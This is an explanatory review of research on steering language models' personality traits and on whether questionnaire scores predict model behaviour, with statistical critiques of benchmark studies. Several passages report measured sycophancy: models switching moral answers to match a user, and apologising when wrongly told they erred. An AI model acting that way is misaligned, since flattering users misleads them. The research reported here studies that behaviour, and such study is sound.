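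One feature per trait was usually enough to move the model's questionnaire scores in either direction, with almost no loss of valid answers. Mean-difference steering did much worse, leaving about 20% of the questions unanswerable for conscientiousness and extraversion and producing almost nothing meaningful for neuroticism. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Zhang and colleagues had checked that a strength of 5 did little damage with their own method but took the strength of 2 for mean-difference steering from earlier work. A lower strength might have done less damage. Steering with internal features has side effects too, and *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) reports a trade-off between expressing a trait and modelling language well.

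### How cleanly do the traits separate?

Cosine similarity measures the overlap between two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. In the three-number example, the openness direction with its length set to 1 is (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the extraversion direction were (0.8, 0.6, 0), the cosine would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.48. A push of 5 units towards openness would also move the model 2.4 units towards extraversion.

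Frising and Balcells found their five directions nearly orthogonal. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found substantial overlap between directions estimated from text labelled high or low on a trait. One likely reason the results differ is that regression fits a direction to predict one trait's score and can discount activity that the traits share, while a plain contrast between high and low text retains it.

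How the model behaves matters more. Bhandari and colleagues steered one trait at a time, interviewed the model with a Big Five questionnaire and had GPT-4o-mini rate its answers from 1 to 5. The table shows Llama-3-8B's rating when steered high minus its rating when steered low, so the largest possible change is 4. For the last column, they first made the five directions exactly orthogonal.

| Trait steered | Change in that trait | Largest change in another trait | Largest change in another trait, orthogonal directions |
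|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | Neuroticism, −3.5 | Neuroticism, −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | Neuroticism, −2.9 | Agreeableness, 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | Neuroticism, −3.1 | Neuroticism, −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | Conscientiousness, 2.8 | Neuroticism, −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | Agreeableness, −3.1 | Agreeableness, −3.1 |

Steering towards openness lowered neuroticism by more than it raised openness. Making the directions orthogonal hardly reduced this side effect and made the text less fluent. Later layers can evidently produce similar behaviour from quite different steering directions. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports the same effect for five traits, including autonomy and persistence. No two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet all five mainly changed how readily the model acted on its own.

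Some of the spillover may come from the rating, since a judge may mark a warm, cheerful reply as open, agreeable and calm. Researchers also disagree about how general the problem is. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering one trait had negligible effects on others. Its tests used different vectors, so the two results could both be right. It makes sense to measure all five traits whenever a researcher steers one.

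When steering a model towards one trait also changes another, it is hard to tell which trait caused a change in a test score. Suppose a researcher steers a model towards openness, which also makes it less neurotic, and it solves more problems. In people, high openness and low neuroticism both go with higher scores, so either change could explain the result. The researcher might then steer the model towards neuroticism and see the score fall. If both vectors mostly move the model between cheerful engagement and gloomy withdrawal, the two results measure the same effect, and counting them as two matches with human findings would exaggerate the agreement with people.

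### Strength, damage and a random push

Steering has no effect if it is too weak and ruins the text if it is too strong. Frising and Balcells got gibberish at strengths above 0.4. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and found that as strength increased, the trait first became more visible and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. Across their 50 behaviours, steered replies averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance, because they often displayed the behaviour instead of answering the question.

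Researchers therefore set limits. Xenos and colleagues count only results where fluency and adherence to the prompt are both above 85%. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, stop increasing the strength when the model completes fewer than 80% of its questionnaires. These limits catch obvious failures but don't ensure accuracy. A model can get a sum wrong while still writing fluent sentences, and its arithmetic may well fail before its grammar does.

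The damage is often greater at one end of a trait than at the other. In earlier work that Bhandari and colleagues cite, fluency was 5.0 when the model was high in openness but 3.8 when it was low. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) notes that a model steered towards low openness may refuse to interact. Either way, the open version would score higher on a test even if openness did not improve reasoning. A trait can also often be pushed further down than up. Zai and colleagues steered eight thinking styles from Jung's theory of personality, which psychologists regard as much less well founded than the Big Five. On a 100-point scale, none rose more than 10.8 points above its unsteered score, but several fell by more than 30. A difference between the high and low versions may therefore come mostly from the low one, so both must be compared with the baseline.

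Sometimes steering fails to change the trait. Bhandari and colleagues' neuroticism vector changed neuroticism by only 0.7 points in Ministral-8B, another small model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested 53 traits and found that steering readily made one model exaggerate or be rude, but did not make it more respectful than it already was. When steering fails to change a trait, an unchanged test score can't show whether the trait affects the score.

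To control for general damage, a researcher can add a random vector of the same length at the same layer and tokens. In the three-number example, the openness vector (3, 0, 4) has a length of 5, and so does (−3, 4, 0). If adding a random vector lowers a maths score by six points and adding the neuroticism vector lowers it by seven, neuroticism can account for about one point of the drop at most. A single random vector might be unusually harmful or harmless, so the researcher should try many. For NPTI, the equivalent is to raise and suppress randomly chosen neurons, with the same numbers in each layer and changes of the same size.

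Chen and colleagues, who used NPTI for their benchmark tests, compared an unsteered baseline with high and low versions of all five traits. On average, all ten versions lowered scores on the multi-step reasoning benchmark BBH and raised them on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. Because these effects appeared for every trait in both directions, they look like a consequence of disturbing the neurons. Researchers could test how much of the effect comes from the disturbance by steering a random set of neurons.

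*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) shows how informative a random control can be, though it tested removing activity instead of adding it. Removing the components relevant to steering eliminated steering's effect, leaving a median of −0.11, where 1 is the full effect. Removing the same number of random components left 0.99.

However, a random direction is a weak control. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a random vector barely overlaps with any particular direction that the model uses, so it may have little effect on later layers. A vector for an irrelevant contrast, such as text about cooking versus text about gardening, would be a stricter control because it follows a direction that does affect the model's output. If steering towards cooking lowers maths scores as much as steering towards neuroticism does, there is little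 reason to attribute the drop to anything like worry.

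## Can a model's personality be measured, and does it predict what the model does?

A researcher who steers a model towards openness and then tests its arithmetic needs to show that openness is what changed. The usual evidence is a personality questionnaire written for people. Psychologists trust these questionnaires because people's scores are repeatable, their answers group together as the five-trait theory implies, and the scores predict some of what people do. A language model's scores can be repeatable under controlled conditions, but its answers often group differently from people's and predict its behaviour poorly.

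Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for psychologists, argues that research on models has to meet two standards. The psychometric standard concerns what a score means, and the causal standard concerns whether the researcher's intervention alone changed the score. Both apply because the same text often serves as the measurement and as the result of the experiment.

In this dual-validity framework, stronger claims require more evidence. To claim that neuroticism makes a model get more sums wrong, a researcher must show that the steering raised neuroticism and that this caused the mistakes. To claim that the model resembles neurotic people in making these mistakes, the researcher also needs human data and must show that the resemblance holds when the wording and task change. To claim that the model makes mistakes for the same reason people do, the researcher needs evidence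 about the model's internal processes.

### Reliability

A reliable measure gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Psychologists check this by giving the same test twice, by giving two versions with different wording, and by seeing whether people answer items about the same trait consistently. When people retake one standard Big Five questionnaire after eight weeks, the two sets of scores correlate at .76 to .84.

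Unreliable scores can't predict much, even if the trait behind them matters. The correction for measurement error from the human research, rearranged, gives

observed r = true r × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of behaviour measure)

Suppose the true correlation between a trait and a behaviour is .35 and the behaviour measure has a reliability of .80. The observed correlation would be .28 with a questionnaire whose reliability is .80, and .20 with one whose reliability is .40.

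Retesting a model shows nothing about its consistency if the software always picks the most likely token. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned sampling on and found, in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, that models' scores varied significantly more between tests than people's did. But Lin describes a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores stayed stable over about four months of testing, across two versions of the model.

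Changes in wording and format cause more trouble, though a person's extraversion would hardly depend on them. Wang and colleagues rephrased the items and found that models' answers shifted. Other researchers got different profiles by labelling the answer options with letters instead of numbers or by reversing their order.

Some models answer related items more consistently than others. Sühr and colleagues, whose 2025 paper Lin discusses, found that models may agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. Post-training may encourage this, since human raters tend to reward agreement. More capable models are not always more consistent. Li, Huang and colleagues tested nine models in *Quantifying AI Psychology* (2024) and found that the small Llama3-8b and Mistral-7b answered related items about as consistently as people do, while the much stronger GPT-4 was less consistent,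 especially on openness.

Even consistent answers are ambiguous evidence of personality, because standard questionnaires are widely available online and a model may have learned from its training text which answers go together. Lin notes that the consistency can disappear when the wording is unfamiliar.

### Do the answers group as people's do?

If the Big Five describe a set of respondents, those who call themselves the life of the party should also tend to say they start conversations, and neither answer should help much to predict how often they say they worry. Factor analysis measures this by giving each item a loading, a number for how strongly the item is related to a factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies beforehand which items belong to which factor, then calculates how well the answers fit.

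Serapio-García and colleagues made a prominent case for giving models personality questionnaires. The 2025 version of their paper, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reports stable profiles that resemble those of people. Against this, Lin cites Sühr and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Peereboom and colleagues. Both found that factor models derived from people fit language models' answers poorly.

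These findings can both be true. A model might score 3.8 on extraversion every week, while its answers to individual items vary together in a different pattern from people's. The score would then be repeatable, but it would be unclear what it measured. For instance, a model that has learned to agree with every flattering statement would score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, and all three scores would reflect a single tendency to give a good impression. This may partly explain why steering a model towards one trait so often shifts the others.

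Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave four newer models information about real people, such as their answers to other surveys, and had each model fill in a Big Five questionnaire as each person would. With answers from Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google, the items fell into the same five groups as they did with people's answers, however much information the model received. With the other three models, this happened only some of the time. No model matched people in how strongly the items went with their groups. More than half of the items differed in this respect, most often those for neuroticism and openness, the two traits with the clearest predictions about test scores in people. Perfect agreement is too strict a standard, though, because even the human answers in a second dataset did not separate cleanly into five groups.

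### Is the format to blame?

Poor results may reflect the questionnaires more than the models. Rating a statement such as "I see myself as curious" requires self-knowledge, and a model may have learned to produce plausible self-descriptions without any information about its own behaviour. Restricting its answer to a number from 1 to 5 also prevents it from giving the kind of output it produces best.

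Lin describes two attempts to measure models' traits and values better. Ye and colleagues, in a study separate from their review, inferred models' values from free text instead of fixed options. The values largely formed the circular pattern that theory predicts, with compatible values next to each other. Lee and colleagues gave models detailed scenarios and had them choose what to do. They found sensible relationships between traits, such as a strong negative one between agreeableness and the "dark" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. These models still chose from a list, so forced choice can't be the only problem. Asking models abstract questions about themselves may be a bigger one.

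The test format can change the score. Mixtral, another open model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a questionnaire, low enough to call it an introvert, but 5 when two other models rated its written response to an everyday situation. That second test had only five situations for the five traits, so its score is not a thorough measurement.

### Measuring a trait with the words that induced it

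Questionnaires are especially weak evidence that a prompt has worked. Suppose a prompt tells a model that it is talkative, energetic and outgoing, and the model then rates the statement "I am talkative". To answer 5, it only has to match a word in the statement with a word in its instructions. Caron and Srivastava had to correct for this kind of copying. Removing the shared words helps only a little, because a model can easily connect "I enjoy parties" with "outgoing". Lin argues more generally that a prompt that specifies the task too strongly may measure how well a model follows instructions.

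Replacing the questionnaire with open-ended questions doesn't fully solve this. When Li and colleagues gave models a description of a personality to play, the average ratings of their written responses rose to almost 5 on every trait. This shows that models can portray a character and that a judge can recognise it, but not that the character's traits now govern how the model works.

Steering and fine-tuning reduce the circularity but don't remove it, because researchers often look in the output for the same vocabulary they used to find the neurons or write the training text. Benchmarks avoid most of this problem, because the answer to a sum about train fares contains no words about parties or worry, so a changed maths score can't come from repeating the prompt. Researchers can do the same by measuring behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention.

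### Self-reports against behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, did this with 12 instruction-tuned models, meaning models whose post-training taught them to follow requests, which also made their questionnaire answers steadier. The smallest had 1.5 billion weights, and the larger ones included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation, the ability to control one's impulses and pursue goals. It also did tasks adapted from psychology:

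- For risk-taking, the model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earned points, and the first bad card lost points and ended the game.
- For social bias, the model assigned words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two groups, such as Black and White.
- For honesty, the model answered factual questions, half of them containing invented names, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. It then rated its confidence in the same answer again. One score measured overconfidence and another measured whether the two ratings agreed.
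- For sycophancy, the model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma and then faced the same dilemma from a user who favoured the opposite answer. The score was how often it switched.

Han and colleagues ran each model repeatedly and tested whether its trait scores predicted its behaviour. For most pairs of trait and task, they based the expected direction of the relationship on human research. Extraverted people, for example, tend to take more risks.

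About 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction human psychology predicts, close to the 50% expected by chance. If traits and behaviour were unrelated, only about 5% of the links should be significant, so either some of the links are real or the analysis treats repeated runs of one model as more independent than they are. The direction could also depend on the size of the model. Higher agreeableness went with more sycophancy in the large models, as expected from people, but with less in the small ones, and both results were significant.

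Only Qwen-235B looked reliably better than chance. Its links ran in the same direction as in people in 23 of the 28 cases (82%) where human research supports a clear prediction. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but neither result was clearly better than chance. Qwen-235B's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because if all 12 models were really at chance, there would be about a one-in-four probability of at least one looking reliably better. But these three models are all large, and most of the small ones scored around 50%, so the test is worth repeating on the much stronger models released since.

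Another difference from human research, which compares people who differ in lasting ways, is that Han and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each language model's runs. Those runs differed only in a short general instruction (such as "You are a helpful assistant"), the amount of randomness in sampling, and chance. A change in extraversion from 3.6 in one run to 3.8 in the next is probably noise, so there is little reason to expect it to predict how many cards the model turns over. A comparable human study would test whether a person gambles more on days when they rate themselves as slightly more extraverted.

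### An agreeable persona

Han and colleagues' second experiment avoids this weakness, because it changed the trait scores a great deal. They added a description of an agreeable character to the prompt and measured both self-reported agreeableness and sycophancy. They then ran a logistic regression, which estimates the probability p that the persona was present from a score:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β × score + other terms

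β measures how strongly a score, in standard deviations, predicts whether the model had the persona. For self-reported agreeableness, β was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (e^3.95). For sycophancy, β was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by only 1.03. The persona could therefore be detected reliably from the questionnaire but hardly at all from the behaviour.

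The full results are a little less stark than those headline figures. Across three ways of wording the persona, β for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and at least one wording gave a significant result. The persona was therefore sometimes associated with a change in behaviour, but even a β of 0.32 multiplies the odds by only 1.4.

A self-regulation persona likewise had no effect on risk-taking. It also changed questionnaire scores in unintended ways. It was more strongly linked to conscientiousness than to self-regulation, and it clearly lowered openness. Zhang and Ma explain that a prompt that makes a character 65 years old may also imply retirement and poor health, because these go together in the training text. In the same way, a description of self-control might suggest someone dutiful and rather unadventurous.

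The experiment is good evidence that a large change in self-report can leave behaviour nearly unchanged. But it covered only one behaviour for each persona, and it tested only prompting. Steering, which changes the model's activations, might have a larger or smaller effect on behaviour.

### Eighty models at work

Studying models as psychologists study people requires many models that differ from the start. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) compared 80 models using records of their work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. The sample of 27,803 records, drawn from 345,667 public ones, covered 12 kinds of task, including programming, customer service and scientific research.

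Another model labelled what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning or looking something up, and a word-counting program analysed its language. This produced 318 measures of behaviour. Zhao and colleagues adjusted them for the type of task and for the software that connects a model to its tools, and kept the 79 that passed three tests:

- A model had to behave similarly in two random halves of its runs on the same kind of task, with a reliability of at least .70.
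- Differences between models had to carry over from one kind of task to another, with an average correlation of at least .30.
- At least 10% of the variation had to lie between models, as opposed to between runs of the same model.

These tests are close to the textbook criteria for a trait in people. A factor analysis then reduced the 79 measures to six factors.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does |
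|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before it acts |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" |
| Energetic | Comments on its own progress, often with cheerful remarks |
| Absolutist | Uses words such as "never", "all" and "always" |

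Some of the factors have names that sound more human than the behaviour they describe. A "responsible" model is polite and writes as though it were working alongside the reader, but the factor is unrelated to whether the model admits its mistakes. The factors are still fairly robust. When Zhao and colleagues left out each kind of task in turn, the planful and deliberate factors reappeared every time, so models do seem to have working habits that persist from one task to another.

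Their questionnaire answers are almost unrelated to those habits. Correlations between the six factors and the self-reported Big Five averaged .11 in absolute value. With 80 models, unrelated scores would average about .09 by chance. Self-reported extraversion correlated at only .07 with the energetic factor, and conscientiousness at .12 with the planful one. Agreeableness correlated negatively, at −.20, with polite and cooperative language. Zhao and colleagues compare these figures with a typical value of about .30 for matching traits and behaviours in people.

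With only 80 models, the correlation of .12 between conscientiousness and planning is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.10 to .33, so the link could still be as strong as it is in people. The agreeableness result does rule out a positive correlation of .30. The overall pattern matches what Han and colleagues found, and it comes from ordinary tasks not designed to expose a gap between answers and actions.

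### Many models or one

A correlation across 80 models is much more like a human correlation than a steering experiment is. Both correlations compare individuals whose differences existed before the study, and both give an r, so it makes sense to compare their sizes. The correlation across models also avoids circularity, because nobody produced a trait in the models by describing it to them.

Steering one model tests what happens when a trait changes and the rest of the model stays the same. If steering towards openness raises a model's reasoning score, this supports a causal claim about the model, whereas the finding in people that it supposedly matches is only a correlation.

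The 80 models are much less independent than people in a survey, since about a dozen developers made all of them and OpenAI alone made at least 18. Successive models from one company share training data and methods, so 80 models provide less information than 80 unrelated people. Models also differ in size, training and age, and any of these could produce a correlation between a trait and performance.

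Zhao and colleagues found that planfulness correlated at .38 with success on tasks, which resembles the human link between conscientiousness and achievement in sustained work. But planfulness also correlated at .42 with release date, so its link with success may reflect differences between older and newer models. Newer models are generally more capable, and developers now train them specifically to work as agents, which may teach them to state plans and, separately, to solve more problems.

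A partial correlation estimates what remains when release date is held constant:

partial r = (r_PS − r_PD × r_SD) / √[(1 − r_PD²)(1 − r_SD²)]

Planfulness correlates .38 with success and .42 with release date, but Zhao and colleagues don't report the correlation between success and release date. Controlling for release date, the correlation between planfulness and success would be .18 if that missing correlation were .60, and about zero if it were .90. Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that planfulness directly aids success therefore goes further than their data allow.

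The measure of planning is also rough. When a person labelled 56 of the same steps, they marked 11 as planning, while the automatic labels marked 22 as planning. Agreement on planning was .22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic labels cover only what appears in the record, so a model whose developer hides its reasoning could seem to plan less than it does. A better test would compare models released at about the same time, or train two copies of one model that differ only in how much practice they get at planning.

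## Does steering neurons move test scores as human research predicts?

On average, steering moves scores in the direction that human research predicts. When Chen and colleagues steered eight models, the versions high in openness or low in neuroticism got more answers right than their opposites. But in the four mid-sized models, every steered version got worse at one kind of reasoning, and the study has no control to separate a trait's effect from the general damage of disturbing thousands of neurons. A simpler rule, that a model scores higher when researchers steer it towards the more likeable end of a trait, fits the results at least as well as the human findings do.

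### The experiment

Chen and colleagues used NPTI, the method that raises the activity of some neurons and suppresses others. They tested whether the effects depend on who built the model by comparing four models of similar size from different developers (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B). To test the effect of size, they added versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion weights, so five of the eight models belong to one family.

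Each model was tested on six benchmarks in eleven conditions, one without steering and ten with the model steered high or low on one of the Big Five traits. The unsteered scores varied widely.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Lowest baseline | Highest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions exactly | 541 | 19.8% | 47.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | Expert knowledge | 12,032 | 14.1% | 63.1% |
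| GPQA | Expert knowledge | 448 | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| BBH | Reasoning in several steps | 6,511 | 11.7% | 78.2% |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 756 | 37.0% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 1,319 | 14.1% | 89.6% |

The software always picked the most likely token, and all eleven conditions used the same questions and settings. This paired design prevents any version from scoring higher through luckier sampling or easier questions, so any change in score comes from the steering. Chen and colleagues conclude that it comes from the induced persona, but steering may change more in a model than a trait.

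They measured the effects in two ways. The accuracy change compares a steered version with the baseline:

ΔAcc(m, p, d) = Acc(m, p, d) − Acc(m, base, d)

Here m is the model, p is the steered version and d is the benchmark. The polarity gap compares the two ends of a trait t:

Gap(m, t, d) = Acc(m, t high, d) − Acc(m, t low, d)

Suppose a model scores 60% unsteered, 58% when steered towards high openness and 45% when steered towards low openness. The accuracy changes are −2 and −15 points, so the polarity gap is +13 points. The gap looks like a benefit of openness, even though steering towards high openness slightly lowered the score.

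### What happened to the scores

In the four mid-sized models, the most consistent effects depended little on which trait Chen and colleagues changed. On IFEval, all ten steered versions improved on average, by between 10.9 and 15.1 points. On BBH, all ten got worse in every model. Steering towards low extraversion caused the largest fall, lowering the four models' average BBH score by 39.5 points, from about 62% to about 22%.

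The models agreed less on GPQA and MuSR. For a typical steered version, about 75% of the models moved in the same direction as the four-model average. This is close to chance. Because each model contributes to the average, four unrelated models would agree with it about 67% of the time if their effects followed a bell curve around zero.

The traits differ in their polarity gaps. The table shows each trait's average gap across models and benchmarks, next to the correlation with general ability that Anglim and colleagues found in people.

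| Trait | Average gap, in points | Average size, ignoring direction | Share of gaps in the average direction | Correlation in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +11.17 | 11.96 | 90.5% | .17 |
| Extraversion | +10.42 | 11.70 | 90.5% | −.01 |
| Agreeableness | +6.50 | 8.06 | 73.8% | .00 |
| Conscientiousness | +5.82 | 6.31 | 88.1% | −.02 |
| Neuroticism | −1.86 | 4.00 | 57.1% | −.08 |

The effects also varied with model size in the Qwen family. Those on BBH and GSM8K were largest at 7 billion weights and almost disappeared at 14 billion, while the effect on IFEval stayed large at every size. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models develop sturdier reasoning that a change of persona hardly affects, while their style remains flexible.

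The predictions used to compare the models with people come from Cybernetic Big Five Theory, Attentional Control Theory and a meta-analysis by Anglim and colleagues. High openness, conscientiousness and extraversion should raise test scores, high neuroticism should lower them, and the effect of agreeableness should depend on the task. In the reported results, 14 of 19 comparisons (73.68%) matched the predictions.

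They argue that inducing a persona changes a model's performance as well as its style, and that the changes recur across models of similar size. They also say that the effects depend heavily on the task and that personas do not improve performance on every task. From the 14 matches, they infer that induced traits capture "functional regularities" like those that link personality and thinking in people, which they find striking because the traits came from altered activations and not from a childhood or a body. They also suggest that similar computations may underlie the link in both cases, which is a much bigger claim than that the effects match in direction.

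### Are 14 matches out of 19 more than luck?

The checks from here on are an independent analysis of published figures, and Chen and colleagues do not make them. Suppose each comparison were a coin toss, with an even chance of matching the prediction. The probability of 14 or more matches would be

P = [C(19,14) + C(19,15) + … + C(19,19)] / 2¹⁹ = 16,664 / 524,288 ≈ 0.03

where C(19,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 19 comparisons match. A result this good would happen by luck about one time in 30, which is respectable but not strong evidence.

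The calculation also assumes that the comparisons are independent, and they are not. The same models supply all of them. If low openness makes a model's replies worse in general, the model will probably score lower on several benchmarks, and each lower score counts as another match. Spillover between traits, such as the fall in neuroticism when Bhandari and colleagues steered towards openness, can also make one change count as two matches. A standard approximation for the number of independent results is

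effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of comparisons and ρ is the average correlation between them. If ρ were only .2, the 19 comparisons would be worth about four. Getting three or more matches out of four is unremarkable, since a coin would do it 31% of the time. Nobody has published the real value of ρ for these data, but it is unlikely to be zero.

The overall count of 14 of 19, or 73.68%, is hard to reconstruct. Chen and colleagues say that high openness did better on 7 of 8 benchmarks, but they used six. The "8" may refer to the eight models. They give the same rate, 87.5%, for conscientiousness, and 57.1% for neuroticism. The smallest counts that could produce these three rates are 7 of 8, 7 of 8 and 4 of 7. These add up to 18 of 23, which is already more than 19 comparisons without extraversion. The total of 19 also can't come from using every benchmark for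 each trait, because six benchmarks would give a multiple of six. The table of gaps has a similar problem. Its percentages all fit a total of 42 results, or seven models on six benchmarks, but the study lists eight models. The 73.68% is therefore less certain than its two decimal places suggest. Chen and colleagues have published their code and data, so someone could settle these questions by recounting.

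### Are the predictions right?

A match also means less if the human prediction is doubtful. Chen and colleagues cite Anglim and colleagues for a correlation of about .35 between openness and intelligence in people. But Anglim and colleagues report only .20, even after correction, and write that the typical result is closer to .20 than .30. They mention an older meta-analysis of only three studies that found a corrected correlation of .33. The mistake makes the human link sound about twice as strong as it is, though it doesn't change the predicted direction for openness.

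It is unclear whether increasing conscientiousness or extraversion should raise or lower scores, since both traits have average correlations close to zero with general ability in people. Chen and colleagues predicted that extraversion would help with "approach-oriented" tasks, where the goal is to pursue a reward, but none of the six benchmarks is obviously such a task.

Extraversion isn't linked to ability in people, so if the models resembled people, steering them towards introversion should make little difference to their scores. It made nearly as much difference as steering openness did, and the extraverted version did better in 90.5% of the model and benchmark pairs. This result doesn't match the evidence on human ability, although Chen and colleagues count extraversion among the traits that behave as theory predicts.

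Only openness and neuroticism have reasonably well-supported predictions for tests of ability. Both average gaps are in the predicted direction, which would happen by chance one time in four. The evidence is much better for openness than for neuroticism, which has the weakest and least consistent effect in these models despite having the second-strongest link to ability in people. If the 57.1% for neuroticism means that 24 of 42 gaps were in the predicted direction, chance alone would produce at least that many about 22% of the time.

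GPQA adds little to any of these comparisons. Each of its 448 questions has four possible answers, so a model that guesses would average 25% and usually score between 21% and 29%. The eight unsteered models scored between 22.8% and 31.5%, and the smallest, with half a billion weights, got the same score as Llama-3-8B. When both steered versions of a model are mostly guessing, which one scores higher is close to random.

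### Better reasoning or less damage?

Even a polarity gap that is large and in the right direction need not mean that the trait helped. Suppose that moving a trait up adds T points to a score and moving it down subtracts T. Suppose too that disturbing the neurons costs D_high points in the high version and D_low in the low version, whatever the neurons have to do with personality. Then

Acc(high) = baseline + T − D_high

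Acc(low) = baseline − T − D_low

Gap = 2T + (D_low − D_high)

The polarity gap is useful because it cancels out the baseline, but it cancels out the damage only if the damage is equal in the high and low versions. There is little reason to expect that with NPTI, because the two versions raise the activations of different neurons and may do so for different numbers of them. If the low version is damaged more, the gap will be positive even when T is zero.

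Every steered version did worse than the baseline on BBH, and the natural explanation is that steering damaged the model. Steering toward low extraversion lowered the score by 39.5 points. If steering toward high extraversion had lowered it by 20, the gap would be +19.5, but the extraverted model would still be much worse at reasoning than the unsteered one. A positive gap on BBH therefore means that the high version lost fewer points than the low version.

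Llama's results on the other reasoning tests support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues list the best score from any single fixed condition on each benchmark. For BBH, MuSR and GSM8K, that score matches the unsteered baseline to two decimal places, so it seems that none of the ten steered versions beat ordinary Llama on any of the three.

The significance tests don't solve this problem. As described, they compare the steered scores with the baseline score. Such a test is good at detecting a change that all the steered versions share, which is what general damage would produce. If high and low openness had equal and opposite effects, those effects would tend to cancel out and the test might not detect them.

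Damage could also explain why the effects fade at 14 billion weights, since a larger model may lose less when some of its neurons behave oddly. Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Persona Cartography* by training small additions to the weights for high and low versions of each Big Five trait. Making these additions stronger lowered scores on MMLU, an older relative of MMLU-Pro, but much less in larger models. The effects may grow up to 7 billion weights partly because smaller models have fewer points to lose. The smallest Qwen model got 11.7% on BBH, so it could not have lost 39.5 points.

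Steering raised every IFEval score, so ordinary damage to the model can't be the explanation. Personality is also an unlikely explanation, because careless, hostile and anxious versions of the model all improved. The unsteered scores are also suspiciously low. Llama-3-8B followed instructions correctly 39.9% of the time in Chen and colleagues' test, but 75.8% when Deng and colleagues tested it with strict scoring. Even the best steered version in Chen and colleagues' study reached only 62.5%. Something in Chen and colleagues' set-up, such as the prompt format or a limit on reply length, may have lowered the unsteered model's score. Steering may have partly undone that effect, which would explain why every persona seemed to help.

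### The same method on the same model

Deng and colleagues' own tests are a useful second look, because they steered Llama-3-8B in the same ten ways. Most versions got slightly worse. Scores fell in nine of ten versions on GSM8K, in nine of ten on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and in eight of ten on IFEval. Subtracting each low score from the matching high score gives these gaps, in points:

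| Trait | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | IFEval, strict scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +3.3 | +1.0 | −2.3 |
| Extraversion | +2.2 | +0.6 | −3.0 |
| Agreeableness | +2.1 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Conscientiousness | +2.2 | +1.7 | +1.0 |
| Neuroticism | −1.9 | −6.3 | −2.1 |

Thirteen of the 15 gaps have the same sign as Chen and colleagues' averages, including all ten for GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, so the pattern of signs is probably not due to chance, at least in this model. But most of the gaps are between 1 and 3 points, whereas Chen and colleagues' average gap for openness was more than 11. They don't report how strong their steering was. If it was stronger than in Deng and colleagues' tests, that could explain both their larger gaps and their much larger losses.

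Neuroticism has the smallest average effect in Chen and colleagues' study but the largest single effect in Deng and colleagues' tests, where the neurotic version lost 7.0 points on CommonsenseQA and no other version lost more than 2.5. Deng and colleagues read its replies and found that its explanations expressed anxiety and a lack of confidence, which they thought had led it to wrong answers. The conscientious version, the only one to beat the baseline on every test, gave detailed reasons for its answers.

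These observations are the best evidence in either study that a trait's content matters, because the score changed along with how the model worked through the question. They are still only suggestive. The conscientious version improved on GSM8K by 0.3 points, or about four questions out of 1,319. The neurotic version's loss is too large to dismiss as easily, but it may have occurred because the neurons that NPTI selects for neuroticism happen to matter more for choosing an answer.

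Steering a matched set of random neurons would help to show whether worry explains the drop on CommonsenseQA. If that also lowered scores by 7 points, worry would not be needed to explain the drop. Deng and colleagues varied the steering strength, the number of neurons and the layers, but neither they nor Chen and colleagues report this control.

Baines and colleagues trained a control version of Llama 3.1 8B with the same procedure as the other versions but told it not to vary on any of the five traits. They measured how often each model apologised after a user wrongly told it that it had made a mistake. This rate changed almost as much in the control as in the version trained to be agreeable. Without the control, they might have attributed nearly all of the agreeable version's change to agreeableness.

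### The likeable end of each trait

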